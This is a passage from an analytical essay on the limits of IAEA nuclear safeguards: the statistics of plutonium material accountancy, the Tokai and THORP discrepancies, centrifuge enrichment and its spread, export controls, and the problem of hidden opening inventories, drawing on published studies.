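If someone took enough plutonium for one bomb, the yearly balance would be only slightly more likely to raise an alarm than if nobody had taken anything. To catch a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, the plant would need a sigma-MUF of 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of the plutonium it handles in a year. Or it could keep the 1% error and handle no more than about 243 kg of plutonium a year, the amount in some 24 tonnes of spent fuel, whereas Japan's Rokkasho plant has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes a year.

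The 1% is the IAEA's figure for plutonium at reprocessing plants. The agency set it in the 1970s from operating experience and still listed it in 2022 as achievable in normal operation. A modern plant may well do better. At 0.5%, which Bonner and colleagues use in an example, the smallest reliably detectable loss falls to 132 kg, still more than 16 significant quantities. The 5% false-alarm rate is fairly high. The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as an example, and at that rate the smallest reliably detectable loss at the 8-tonne plant rises from 263 kg to about 318 kg.

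### What monthly balances gain

A plant that closes its material balance every month handles only 667 kg between stocktakes. A 1% error on that is 6.7 kg, so a monthly balance would catch a theft of 22 kg within a month, whereas a theft would have to reach 263 kg for a yearly balance to catch it. But with twelve tests a year at a 5% false-alarm rate each, a plant that had lost nothing would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. If the inspectors tighten the threshold to hold the yearly rate at 5%, the detectable loss rises to about 28 kg. Weekly balances would bring it down to about 7 kg, just under one significant quantity.

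These figures are optimistic because they assume that the error shrinks along with the amount handled. Staff also have to measure what is in the tanks and pipes, and the error in that measurement does not shrink. They also cannot stop every week for a full stocktake, which takes about a week at a large plant (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). With "near-real-time accountancy", operators instead estimate the stock from instruments while the plant runs, and the value of the frequent balances depends on how accurate those estimates are.

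Slow theft is harder to catch because someone who takes 8 kg a month would set off few monthly alarms. Inspectors would have to add up the twelve monthly results to see the pattern. But each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so the stocktakes in between cancel out and the sum is the yearly MUF.

The sum is no more accurate than the yearly balance because much of the error is systematic. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, and its effect fades as measurements accumulate. Systematic error, such as that from a badly calibrated scale, pushes every result in the same direction until someone recalibrates the instrument. If a plant measures a total amount $A$ in $n$ equal batches, with random error $r$ on each batch and systematic error $s$ on all of them, the error of the total is

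$$\sigma = A\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{n} + s^2}.$$

With 8 tonnes in 400 batches, a random error of 1% on each batch contributes only 4 kg to the total error. A systematic error of 1% contributes the full 80 kg, however many batches there are. If the operator could recalibrate independently each month, the twelve systematic errors would partly cancel, and the total error would fall to about 23 kg. That reduction would come from the recalibration, so the plant would get it even if it closed its material balance only once a year.

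The statisticians Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech proved a general version of this point in the 1980s. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), a manual for accountancy software from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, summarises their result. When nobody knows the pattern of a slow theft in advance, the best test for it uses only the opening and closing states of the whole period. Balances over shorter periods or smaller areas do not improve the chance of detecting such a theft and can reduce it, but they help to locate a loss and catch sudden losses sooner.

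Bonner and colleagues, most of them at the IAEA, simulated a year of monthly balances and compared 13 statistical tests. In one simulated plant, a shared systematic error made the monthly results strongly correlated. When a loss of three times one month's sigma-MUF occurred mid-year, the best tests caught it 98% of the time. When the plant lost 0.3 sigma-MUF every month, which adds up to slightly more over the year, no test caught it more than 11% of the time. Some tests caught the same slow loss 74% of the time in another plant, where most of the error came from measuring a large stock. In that plant, an error in one month's closing stock reversed itself in the next month's balance.

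### Tokai and THORP

Operators at Tokai, Japan, have made plutonium fuel and reprocessed spent fuel for decades, and Lyman describes several discrepancies there. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility opened in 1988 to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Unusually large amounts of powder, known as hold-up, stuck to its equipment. PNC, which ran the facility, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory to design an instrument that measured the hold-up through the walls of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, but the measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%.

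By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Even if all of it was stuck in the equipment, a 15% error in measuring it there would be more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the theft of a significant quantity. The agency wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the powder directly, and PNC resisted. That year the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. PNC then shut the plant, spent about $100 million to clean out and replace gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure, that MUF was below 10 kg. A remainder of just under 10 kg would still exceed one significant quantity.

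The discrepancy at the Tokai reprocessing plant was larger and took far longer to become public. The plant opened in 1977. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium in the spent fuel than reactor operators had calculated, a gap of nearly 3% of all the plutonium it had handled. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg of the gap to liquid waste, 12 kg to the empty metal tubes left over from the fuel, and 29 kg to decay into americium, which left 59 kg. Lyman doubts that such precise figures are possible, because plutonium in waste is so hard to measure. The remaining 59 kg is a little under 1% of the plant's total, which the usual measurement error could explain, but it is also more than seven significant quantities.

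Old scrap from fuel research at Tokai contained another 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, according to press reports from the 1990s. Much of it was so impure that the instruments had an uncertainty of 10% to 50%, compared with the IAEA's standard of 4%. Japan and the IAEA agreed only in 1998 on a five-year programme to turn the scrap into a uniform material that inspectors could sample properly.

Lyman reports no evidence of theft in any of the Tokai cases. They mattered because, for years, nobody could have used the accounts to rule it out.

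A leak at the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield, England, showed how long material accounting can take to reveal a large loss. Starting in the summer of 2004, a broken pipe at one of the two tanks where staff measured incoming plutonium leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed cell. The liquid contained about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, which is nearly 24 significant quantities of plutonium. By Lyman's account, several safety indicators were malfunctioning. In March 2005, eight months after the leak began, THORP's safeguards department noticed that the amounts measured at the plant did not match what the reactor operators had shipped. Staff confirmed the leak about a month later.

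The accountants found the leak when the safety systems had not, but they took eight months. The target for a single significant quantity of separated plutonium is one month. In the 8-tonne plant above, a yearly balance would have about a 77% chance of raising an alarm over a loss of 190 kg, but only when the year's books closed. In 2001, officials of the operator, BNFL, and of Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, had told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at THORP. After the leak, BNFL said in its own review that the accounting system was never meant to track material that closely. Euratom had access to data from the plant and ran its own tests, but Lyman found no sign that its inspectors noticed the leak any earlier.

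### Miller's criticism

The IAEA aimed to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within one month, with a 90 to 95% chance of detection and no more than 5% false alarms. In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that large plants handling plutonium in bulk could not meet this goal with the methods of the time. He applied the 3.29 rule to Rokkasho, then still a plan, and found that a yearly balance would reliably reveal only losses above 246 kg.

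He also argued that the IAEA should treat the goal as a standard that safeguards must meet, because otherwise safeguards would lose credibility and national accounting systems would do less to deter theft by insiders. This part of his case is more contestable. Cochran (2005) points out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the IAEA's standing group of safeguards advisers offered the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

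For some years the IAEA used a looser "accountancy verification goal" for large plants, based on what instruments could detect. It seems to have dropped this goal by 1991. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, another American advocacy group, notes that some people thought dropping the goal tightened standards, but suggests it also hid how poor the method was.

Miller named three improvements that could change his conclusion: smaller measurement errors in the chemical process, weekly near-real-time balances, and better measurement of plutonium in waste. Lyman reviewed them in 2005 and found little progress on any. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reached much the same view. Both reviews cite as evidence that the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was still 1% in 2001, the same as in 1990. This evidence is weak,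 because the figure dates from the 1970s and the agency has not revised it to reflect changes in the instruments. Lyman's point about waste is stronger, since newer neutron counters still measure plutonium poorly when it is dilute, impure or unevenly spread.

Bonner and colleagues, statisticians at the IAEA, write that plants with a large throughput cannot reduce sigma-MUF enough to detect one significant quantity with 95% probability.

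Lyman also argues that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people would accept more false alarms to catch more thefts. For the 8-tonne plant this would help little, because even with a 20% false-alarm rate, the yearly balance would reliably catch only losses above about 199 kg. Kuperman and colleagues warn that past experience suggests operators plagued by false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

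The problem concerns only a few plants. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 commercial enrichment, reprocessing and MOX plants operating worldwide, some in nuclear-weapon states.

### Seals, cameras and process monitoring

The usual reply to Miller is that inspectors do not rely on the balance alone. Measurement error can hide that 8 kg is missing, but a thief still has to move the plutonium out of a tank or glovebox and through a door, and inspectors can watch these routes. The IAEA calls this containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, tanks and containers, with the seals on them. Surveillance means cameras, other recording devices and inspectors' own observations. Radiation detectors at doorways can also detect passing plutonium. Together these give continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that material the inspectors have already verified has not been changed or moved.

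Process monitoring tracks plant operations using data such as tank levels and flow rates. A transfer at an odd hour, or a tank that empties more slowly than it should, may indicate diversion long before staff close the material balance.

This reply seems right, but it leaves most of the assurance dependent on a probability that nobody can measure well. Suppose cameras and seals have an 80% chance (a figure invented for illustration) of revealing the theft of 8 kg, and the yearly balance has a 6% chance. If the two work independently, together they have an 81% chance, barely more than the cameras and seals alone. Bonner and colleagues call the detection probability of smart cameras and remote radiation detectors "difficult to quantify". The same is true of $d$, the chance that a search would find something, in the formula for the broader conclusion.

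Seals and cameras also fail, and inspectors then have to measure the material again. This is easy in an item store, where they can recount the assemblies and test a sample. In a large reprocessing plant, a new measurement reintroduces an error of tens of kilograms. Where measuring is difficult, the IAEA uses two separate seals or cameras so that the failure of one does not break the record.

Reprocessing plants have seals on some tanks of plutonium solution and cameras at the pools where spent fuel arrives, but Kuperman and colleagues note that inspectors cannot seal or film many other parts because the plants are a maze of pipes, valves and pumps. States and companies also keep some equipment secret. In 2004, IAEA officials found large areas of Brazil's Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings, and Brazil at first kept them from inspecting equipment there. The two sides agreed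 on access later that year.

Rokkasho shows what inspectors can do when a state helps. The IAEA, Japan and the operator planned its safeguards together from the early 1990s. Members of the team that developed the safeguards named open and full cooperation as the most important reason for their success. Lyman takes this as a warning, because safeguards matter most where a state does not cooperate. He also objects that the IAEA has to share its on-site laboratory with the operator.

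The leak at THORP is a poor test of cameras and seals, because the plutonium never left the building and a detector at the door would have had nothing to register. It reflects worse on process monitoring, because tens of cubic metres of liquid leaked from a pipe over months without being noticed.

### Is 8 kilograms too much?

Miller took the significant quantity as given. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, has argued that it is far too large, and that the IAEA should cut its values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. That would mean roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. Cochran reproduces the NRDC's estimates of how much plutonium a bomb needs, which depend on its explosive yield and on the skill of its designers:

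| Yield (kilotons of TNT) | Low skill | Medium skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 kg | 1.5 kg | 1 kg |
| 5 | 4 kg | 2.5 kg | 1.5 kg |
| 10 | 5 kg | 3 kg | 2 kg |
| 20 | 6 kg | 3.5 kg | 3 kg |

For a low-skill state that wants a bomb with the Nagasaki yield of about 20 kilotons, the table gives 6 kg, which is close to the IAEA's 8 kg after the allowance for losses. An expert team that would settle for one kiloton, which could still destroy the centre of a city, needs 1 kg. The IAEA and the NRDC therefore disagree mainly about which bomb-maker safeguards should guard against. The IAEA defines its quantity as an amount for which the possibility of making an explosive "cannot be excluded". This wording supports the NRDC's position, because the agency cannot exclude that a state has good designers or wants a small bomb.

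The significant quantity for uranium triples when enrichment falls below 20%, so 375 kg of uranium counts as three significant quantities at 20% but as one just below it. Cochran notes that the material, once enriched to bomb grade, would supply three times the significant quantity for HEU.

Measurement error would hide just as much plutonium if the unit were smaller. The yearly balance of the 8-tonne plant would still miss most thefts of less than 100 kg, but 100 kg would count as 100 bombs instead of 12. A smaller unit would also make the goal harder to meet at small plants. With a 1% error, the most plutonium a plant could handle in a year and still reliably catch the loss of one unit would fall from 243 kg to about 30 kg.

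## Rarity: the few ways to obtain weapon-usable material

Even a precise material balance covers only material recorded in the books. A state that wants weapon-usable uranium or plutonium outside the books has few possible sources, and inspectors who know what those sources look like can search for them.

### Common ore, scarce bomb material

Uranium itself is common. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist*, which summarises its biennial survey with the IAEA, puts the world's identified recoverable resources at 7,934,500 tonnes at the start of 2023. That is almost 800,000 significant quantities of natural uranium.

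This uranium has the same low share of uranium-235 practically everywhere, and no one has found a deposit near the threshold for HEU. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Thorium is slightly more abundant than uranium and can become uranium-233, another bomb material, but only through irradiation, which in practice requires a reactor that already runs on uranium or plutonium.

*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) estimates that the world's weapon-usable material at the beginning of 2025 comprised about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, not counting material in irradiated fuel. The panel, a group of independent experts, breaks these totals down by state in an appendix to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

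| Holder | HEU (tonnes) | Separated plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 193 |
| United States | 476 | 87.8 |
| France | 29 | 105 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 120 |
| China | 14 | 3 |
| India | 6 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 0.6 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| North Korea | uncertain | 0.04 |
| Japan | within "other states" | 44.4 |
| Iran | 0.3 | none |
| Other states | more than 4 | about 3 |

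The world's weapon-usable material amounts to more than 100,000 significant quantities, so it is scarce only outside a small group of states. The nine nuclear-armed states own about 97% of it. Japan owns most of the rest, but keeps only 8.6 of its 44.4 tonnes of plutonium at home and the remainder in France and Britain. At the start of 2025, all the HEU in non-nuclear-weapon states was under international safeguards, but the worldwide total under safeguards was only about 10 tonnes.

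The estimates for the nuclear-armed states are also rough. The panel gives Russia's military HEU as 672 tonnes, plus or minus 120. The margin alone equals more than 4,000 significant quantities. For France, the panel puts the military stock at 25 tonnes but cites a 2014 analysis that suggests 6 to 10 tonnes. An inspector who had to certify that Russia was hiding nothing would start with an uncertainty larger than the stock of any state except Russia and the United States. In most non-nuclear-weapon states, by contrast, the starting stock is tiny or zero.

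### Separative work

How large a secret enrichment plant would have to be depends on how much sorting it has to do. Engineers measure this effort as separative work. In the notation of the material balance for an enrichment plant, with $F$, $P$ and $W$ for the weights of feed, product and tails and $x$ for the share of uranium-235 in each, the separative work is

$$\Delta U = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

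The physicist Paul Dirac derived the value function $V$, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. $\Delta U$ therefore measures how far the plant has separated the isotopes. The unit of $\Delta U$, the separative work unit, has the dimensions of mass but does not measure an amount of uranium or energy.

One significant quantity of uranium at 90% enrichment is 27.8 kg. To make it from natural uranium, leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails, a plant needs 6,062 kg of feed and produces 6,035 kg of tails. The product and tails terms are about 49 and 34,828. Subtracting the feed term, about 29,517, gives about 5,360 separative work units.

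The amount of separative work required depends on how much uranium the operator is willing to waste. With tails of 0.4%, the plant needs only about 4,700 units but uses 8 tonnes of feed. With tails of 0.2%, it needs 6,300 units and 4.9 tonnes. A state with few centrifuges and plenty of ore would choose the higher tails level.

Most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning, when the plant has to handle a great deal of uranium-238 for each gram of uranium-235. The table shows the work left to produce one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90%, if the operator starts from already enriched uranium and returns the leftovers to the plant at the natural concentration.

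| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed | Units still needed | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6.1 tonnes | 5,360 | 0% |
| 3.5% | 890 kg | 1,500 | 72% |
| 10% | 270 kg | 740 | 86% |
| 20% | 130 kg | 430 | 92% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 110 | 98% |

Power-reactor fuel is therefore much closer to bomb material than one would expect from its low enrichment. In May 2025, Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for nearly ten significant quantities. Enriching that stock to weapons grade would take only about 1,100 separative work units.

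An enrichment plant large enough to fuel power reactors is also large by military standards. One big reactor uses some 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes about 125,000 units to enrich to 4.5%. The same effort would yield 23 significant quantities of HEU. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculated that one-eighth of a commercial plant with a capacity of 4 million units a year, suitably rearranged, could produce 17 significant quantities a month. That is about 2,450 units for each, less than half of what natural uranium would require, so the calculation must assume partly enriched feed.

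### Who enriches and who reprocesses

The panel lists 14 states with significant enrichment plants, although some of the plants are idle or damaged. Nine states have reprocessing plants, including Japan, whose plant has not opened. The capacities in the table are sums of the panel's figures for individual plants.

| State | Enrichment (thousand units a year) | Reprocessing (tonnes of spent fuel a year) |
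|---|---|---|
| Russia | 29,000 | 620, partly still starting up |
| China | 10,700–11,700 | 50, with 400 more built but of uncertain status |
| France | 7,500 | 2,000 |
| Netherlands | 5,100 | none |
| United Kingdom | 4,500 | none since 2022 |
| United States | 4,300 | 15 |
| Germany | 3,600 | none |
| Japan | 75, not operating | 800, opening planned for 2027 |
| Iran | 59–78 before the June 2025 strikes | none |
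| Brazil | 50–60 | none |
| Pakistan | 30–45, plus a plant of unknown size | 70–140 |
| India | 17–31 | 350 |
| Argentina | 20, with no evidence of production | none |
| North Korea | 8–16, plus at least one other plant | 100–150 |
| Israel | none listed | 40–100 |

The world's enrichment plants can together do about 65 million units of separative work a year. A significant quantity of HEU takes 5,400 units, so the plants could make some 12,000 significant quantities a year if they made only HEU. At the same rate, North Korea's small plant at Yongbyon could make one and a half to three significant quantities a year, and Pakistan's at Kahuta between five and eight. A hidden plant that made one a year would have less than a ten-thousandth of the world's capacity, so nobody could infer its existence from the enrichment market.

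Reprocessing capacities look small by comparison, but a plant can recover 8 kg of plutonium by reprocessing only 0.8 tonnes of spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor, or 2 tonnes from a reactor that runs on natural uranium.

### The plan of 1946

American officials recognized early that control could focus on a few steps. In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs. It wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

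Only the heaviest nuclei can sustain a chain reaction, and uranium is the only natural material occurring in any quantity that can do so. The consultants argued that protection would be vastly harder if people could release atomic energy from clay or iron. Because this was impossible, they concluded that the problem had "definable boundaries".

Within those boundaries the consultants sorted activities into safe and dangerous ones. An activity was dangerous if it helped solve one of the main problems of making a bomb, which were finding the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. They classed uranium mining, all enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors, plutonium extraction plants and research on atomic explosives as dangerous. They considered medical tracers and small research reactors safe. They also considered power reactors safe, with some supervision,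 if they ran on "denatured" fuel, in which another substance made the fissile material unsuitable for bombs.

They warned that this boundary would move, and it did. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 still guards against its use in a weapon, but the IAEA now treats almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes as usable in one.

The consultants concluded unanimously that there was "no prospect of security" in a ban on atomic weapons that relied only on inspection. Much of the work for power and for bombs is identical, so an inspector would have to judge an operator's intentions. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job looking for bad faith. One estimate was that a single gaseous diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors.

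The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run its dangerous plants. Inspection would still be vital, but it would be simpler. Because no one else could lawfully mine or enrich uranium, any mine or plant outside the authority's control would be a danger signal in itself, whatever its owner said it was for.

The American proposal that grew out of the report failed at the United Nations because the Soviet Union opposed it. The NPT later allowed states to enrich and reprocess under inspection, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected. But part of their danger signal survives. A non-nuclear-weapon state may run a declared enrichment plant, but if inspectors find one it should have declared and did not, they have evidence of a violation without having to prove what the product was for.

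### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

In 1946 a secret enrichment plant seemed almost impossible, because the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous. The consultants wrote that this would "quite probably" always be true, but that it was "not a law of nature".

The main method of the following decades was gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. Molecules with uranium-235 are slightly lighter and get through slightly more often. The separation factor of a stage is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (Physics Today, 2008) give it as at most 1.004 for gaseous diffusion. For a centrifuge it is typically 1.2 to 1.5.

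The small difference per stage has a large effect on the size of a plant. In an ideal arrangement of stages, called a cascade, each stage raises the isotope ratio by the square root of the separation factor $\alpha$. To go from natural uranium to 90% the ratio has to rise about 1,257-fold, so the number of stages is

$$N = \frac{\ln 1257}{\ln\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 1.004 this gives nearly 3,600 stages, and with 1.5 it gives 35. Wood and colleagues put the number for a first-generation centrifuge plant at 30 to 40.

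A diffusion plant also needs hundreds or thousands of large compressors, and it draws about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor. A typical centrifuge plant draws about 160, roughly as much as a restaurant kitchen or other food business. Only two diffusion plants remain on the panel's list, one in China and the Argentine plant, which shows no sign of production.

Centrifuges also shortened the time scale. Each machine holds only a few grams of gas, which passes through in less than an hour. An operator can feed low-enriched uranium back into the same cascades and start to make HEU within days.

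A secret centrifuge plant would be hard to find from a distance. Wood and colleagues write that it can occupy an ordinary-looking industrial building and that its heat is too faint for infrared cameras. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so little gas leaks out, and the leaks can't be detected from more than a few kilometres away. In their example, 5,904 centrifuges of an early Pakistani type could make more than 90 kg of HEU a year from natural uranium. About 1,800 of these machines could make one significant quantity a year. They would fit in a building of 500 square metres, which would draw 80 kilowatts at 160 watts per square metre.

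### Kemp's objection

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, R. Scott Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He concludes that governments can no longer rely much on withholding technology to keep states from building centrifuges.

Milan (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. The diffusion technology of the 1940s used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp put its cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

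The evidence is mainly historical. Kemp studied the centrifuge programmes of about 20 countries, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen, and used declassified American and British government studies of how hard such programmes would be. He found that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 had no outside help. He agrees with Kemp that policy should give more weight to why states want weapons.

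This is a serious problem for a finding of no undeclared material, because a plant of the kind Kemp describes would give off little heat, release almost nothing and need no suspicious imports. If a weapons programme consisted only of such plants, the chance $d$ that a search would find an indication of it might be very low in any state with competent engineers.

Kemp makes a stronger case that states can build centrifuges than that they can run a secret plant. Many of the programmes in the sample never produced HEU, and some were not trying to hide. Making one good centrifuge is also easier than keeping 1,800 running for a year. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp says that states still have to know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked the institutions for it. Kemp also grants that controls slow a programme down and make high-performance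 machines harder to build.

The overall record of weapons projects fits an institutional explanation better than a technological one. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts every dedicated project begun before 1970 as a success, with an average duration of about seven years. Only three of the ten begun since then have succeeded, although the technology had become easier. This supports Kemp's view that technical difficulty no longer decides the outcome. It does not show that controls and inspections achieve nothing, because the later projects faced both, and many of the most capable states had by then promised not to build weapons.

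### The Khan network and export controls

The best-known spread of centrifuges relied on foreign technology, unlike Kemp's pattern of states working alone. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. After India's nuclear test of 1974, he copied centrifuge designs, took them to Pakistan and used European suppliers to build the plant that supplied Pakistan's bomb programme. He then sold old parts and blueprints abroad. Iran received its first centrifuge parts in 1987, and Libya and North Korea were also customers. Iraq turned down an offer because it feared a trap.

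Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that buying from the Khan network slowed states down and exposed them, rather than giving them an easy way around the bottleneck. Urenco had already abandoned the centrifuge design that Khan took, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. Buyers also lacked the designers' unwritten knowledge of why they had chosen particular materials and tolerances. Citing Kemp, Montgomery notes that Pakistan needed six years to complete its version, while states that developed simpler machines themselves needed two on average. Because the network's customers all used the same parts, foreign intelligence services knew what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, stopped while it was carrying parts they had tracked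 from the factory. Libya then gave up its programme.

Montgomery calls the net effect a success for non-proliferation, which goes too far. The two-year average comes from countries with capable industries, and Montgomery also reports Khan as saying that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure and trained people. Without help, such states might have taken much longer or failed. Iran's programme also stayed secret for about 15 years, until people outside any government revealed it in 2002. The point about exposure is stronger, and it matters more for verification, because a state that buys parts leaves a trail of orders, payments and shipments that a state working alone would not.

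Export controls make use of this trail. After India's test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to sell certain equipment and materials only under conditions. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, they added goods that also have ordinary uses, such as certain high-strength steels and machine tools. After the exposure of Khan's network, the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt export controls and make private trafficking a crime. These controls both block purchases and help governments detect secret programmes. North Korea's orders for aluminium tubes with dimensions suited to centrifuges helped reveal its programme. Orders can also raise false alarms, as when tubes that Iraq ordered turned out to be for rocket motors.

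The University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies, CISSM (2023), judges that cooperative controls on nuclear technology were weaker than some had hoped but lasted better than attempts to simply deny adversaries conventional technology. This is compatible with Kemp's argument if controls mostly affect states that need imports and aren't determined enough to wait.

### What else a secret programme needs

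To produce one significant quantity a year, a centrifuge hall needs about 6 tonnes of natural uranium in the form of 9 tonnes of hexafluoride, a gas that a chemical plant has to make. Wood and colleagues accept that inspectors may never find a hidden hall directly. They propose that safeguards closely track unenriched hexafluoride from the conversion plant onwards, so that a state could not easily supply such a hall from its declared industry. Low-enriched uranium needs even closer tracking, because less than a tonne of it would be enough for one significant quantity.

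This is the best reply to Kemp, though the amounts involved limit it. Nine tonnes of hexafluoride fit into a single standard shipping cylinder. At a conversion plant that handled 10,000 tonnes of uranium a year with a measurement error of 0.3%, the figure the IAEA expects at a fuel factory, measurement alone could not rule out the loss of 30 tonnes, the feed for about five significant quantities. Plants of that size exist in only a few countries. A state could also mine its own ore and build a small, secret conversion plant that made 25 kg of gas a day. But the plant would use fluorine and hydrofluoric acid, and soil or dust samples could reveal particles of any uranium it released.

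The plutonium route is harder to hide. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes a little less than a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so making 8 kg a year takes a reactor of about 30 megawatts. The reactor would release nearly 400 times as much heat as the 80-kilowatt centrifuge building, into a river or through cooling towers. The fuel then has to go to a reprocessing plant, where chopping it up releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect downwind. A state with declared power reactors could divert spent fuel instead of building a secret reactor, but inspectors count the fuel assemblies.

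However, a reactor gives off no heat until it runs, and Syria's building at Dair Alzour was destroyed before it began operating. Centrifuge plants can sometimes be detected. Montgomery credits heat with the probable discovery of a hidden enrichment plant at Kangson in North Korea, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Wood and colleagues that infrared imaging cannot find such plants. One probable discovery does not show that such methods work in general.

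Each additional step gives the searchers another chance to notice something. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's search has a 20% chance of noticing the centrifuge hall, a 30% chance of noticing the feed or its conversion, and a 20% chance of noticing the program through purchases or an informant. If these chances are independent, the search has a 55% chance of noticing at least one sign. Finding nothing that year would lower a 5% suspicion of a hidden program only to about 2%.

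### Physics, industry and politics

Part of the bottleneck comes from physics. Uranium is the only natural starting material, and its two main isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant must separate molecules that differ in weight by less than 1%. Making plutonium in quantity requires an intense source of neutrons, in practice a reactor. The separative work needed to produce a bomb's worth of HEU does not change over time.

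The amount of building, electricity and skill needed to enrich uranium depends on industrial technology, and it has changed enormously. Any limit that rests on a difficult manufacturing process can weaken in this way, which matters for agreements that would rely on the small number of factories making AI accelerators. Lasers, which can pick out one isotope by the light it absorbs, may bring another change to enrichment. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2026) reported in March that the company Global Laser Enrichment would build a plant at Paducah, Kentucky.

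Much of the remaining scarcity is political. Governments choose not to sell HEU or separated plutonium on an open market, and more than 20 states have pledged to reduce their civilian stocks of HEU. By Kemp's estimate, far more states could enrich uranium than do, and most states that developed centrifuges never made a weapon. Kemp attributes this restraint to security ties, trade and the stigma attached to nuclear weapons. If these influences weakened, inspectors would have many more places to search.

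## From balanced books to no hidden stock

Material accounting cannot detect an old stock that a state leaves out of its first report to the IAEA, or the output of a secret plant.

### The opening inventory

Suppose a state owns 500 kg of separated plutonium when its safeguards agreement comes into force. It declares 460 kg and puts the other 40 kg, five significant quantities, in a bunker. Inspectors measure the declared plutonium and find 460 kg. A year later, after no deliveries or shipments, they find 460 kg again, and MUF is zero. In general, if the state hides an amount $H$ throughout, both stocktakes miss it:

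$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening} - H + \text{increases} - \text{decreases}) - (\text{closing} - H).$$

The two $H$ terms cancel, so MUF is the same whether the state hides nothing or 40 tonnes. Balances that close year after year are therefore no evidence against a hidden stock.

For many states this matters little. A country that has never enriched uranium or reprocessed fuel has no past production to hide, and the foreign suppliers of its reactor fuel keep records that inspectors can compare with its initial report. If a state made fissile material before inspections began, inspectors have to estimate the total, subtract what the state used or lost, and compare the rest with its declaration. An estimate accurate to within 3% could miss 300 grams of plutonium if the state had made 10 kg, but 3 tonnes, or 375 significant quantities, if it had made 100 tonnes.

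### Iraq, 1991

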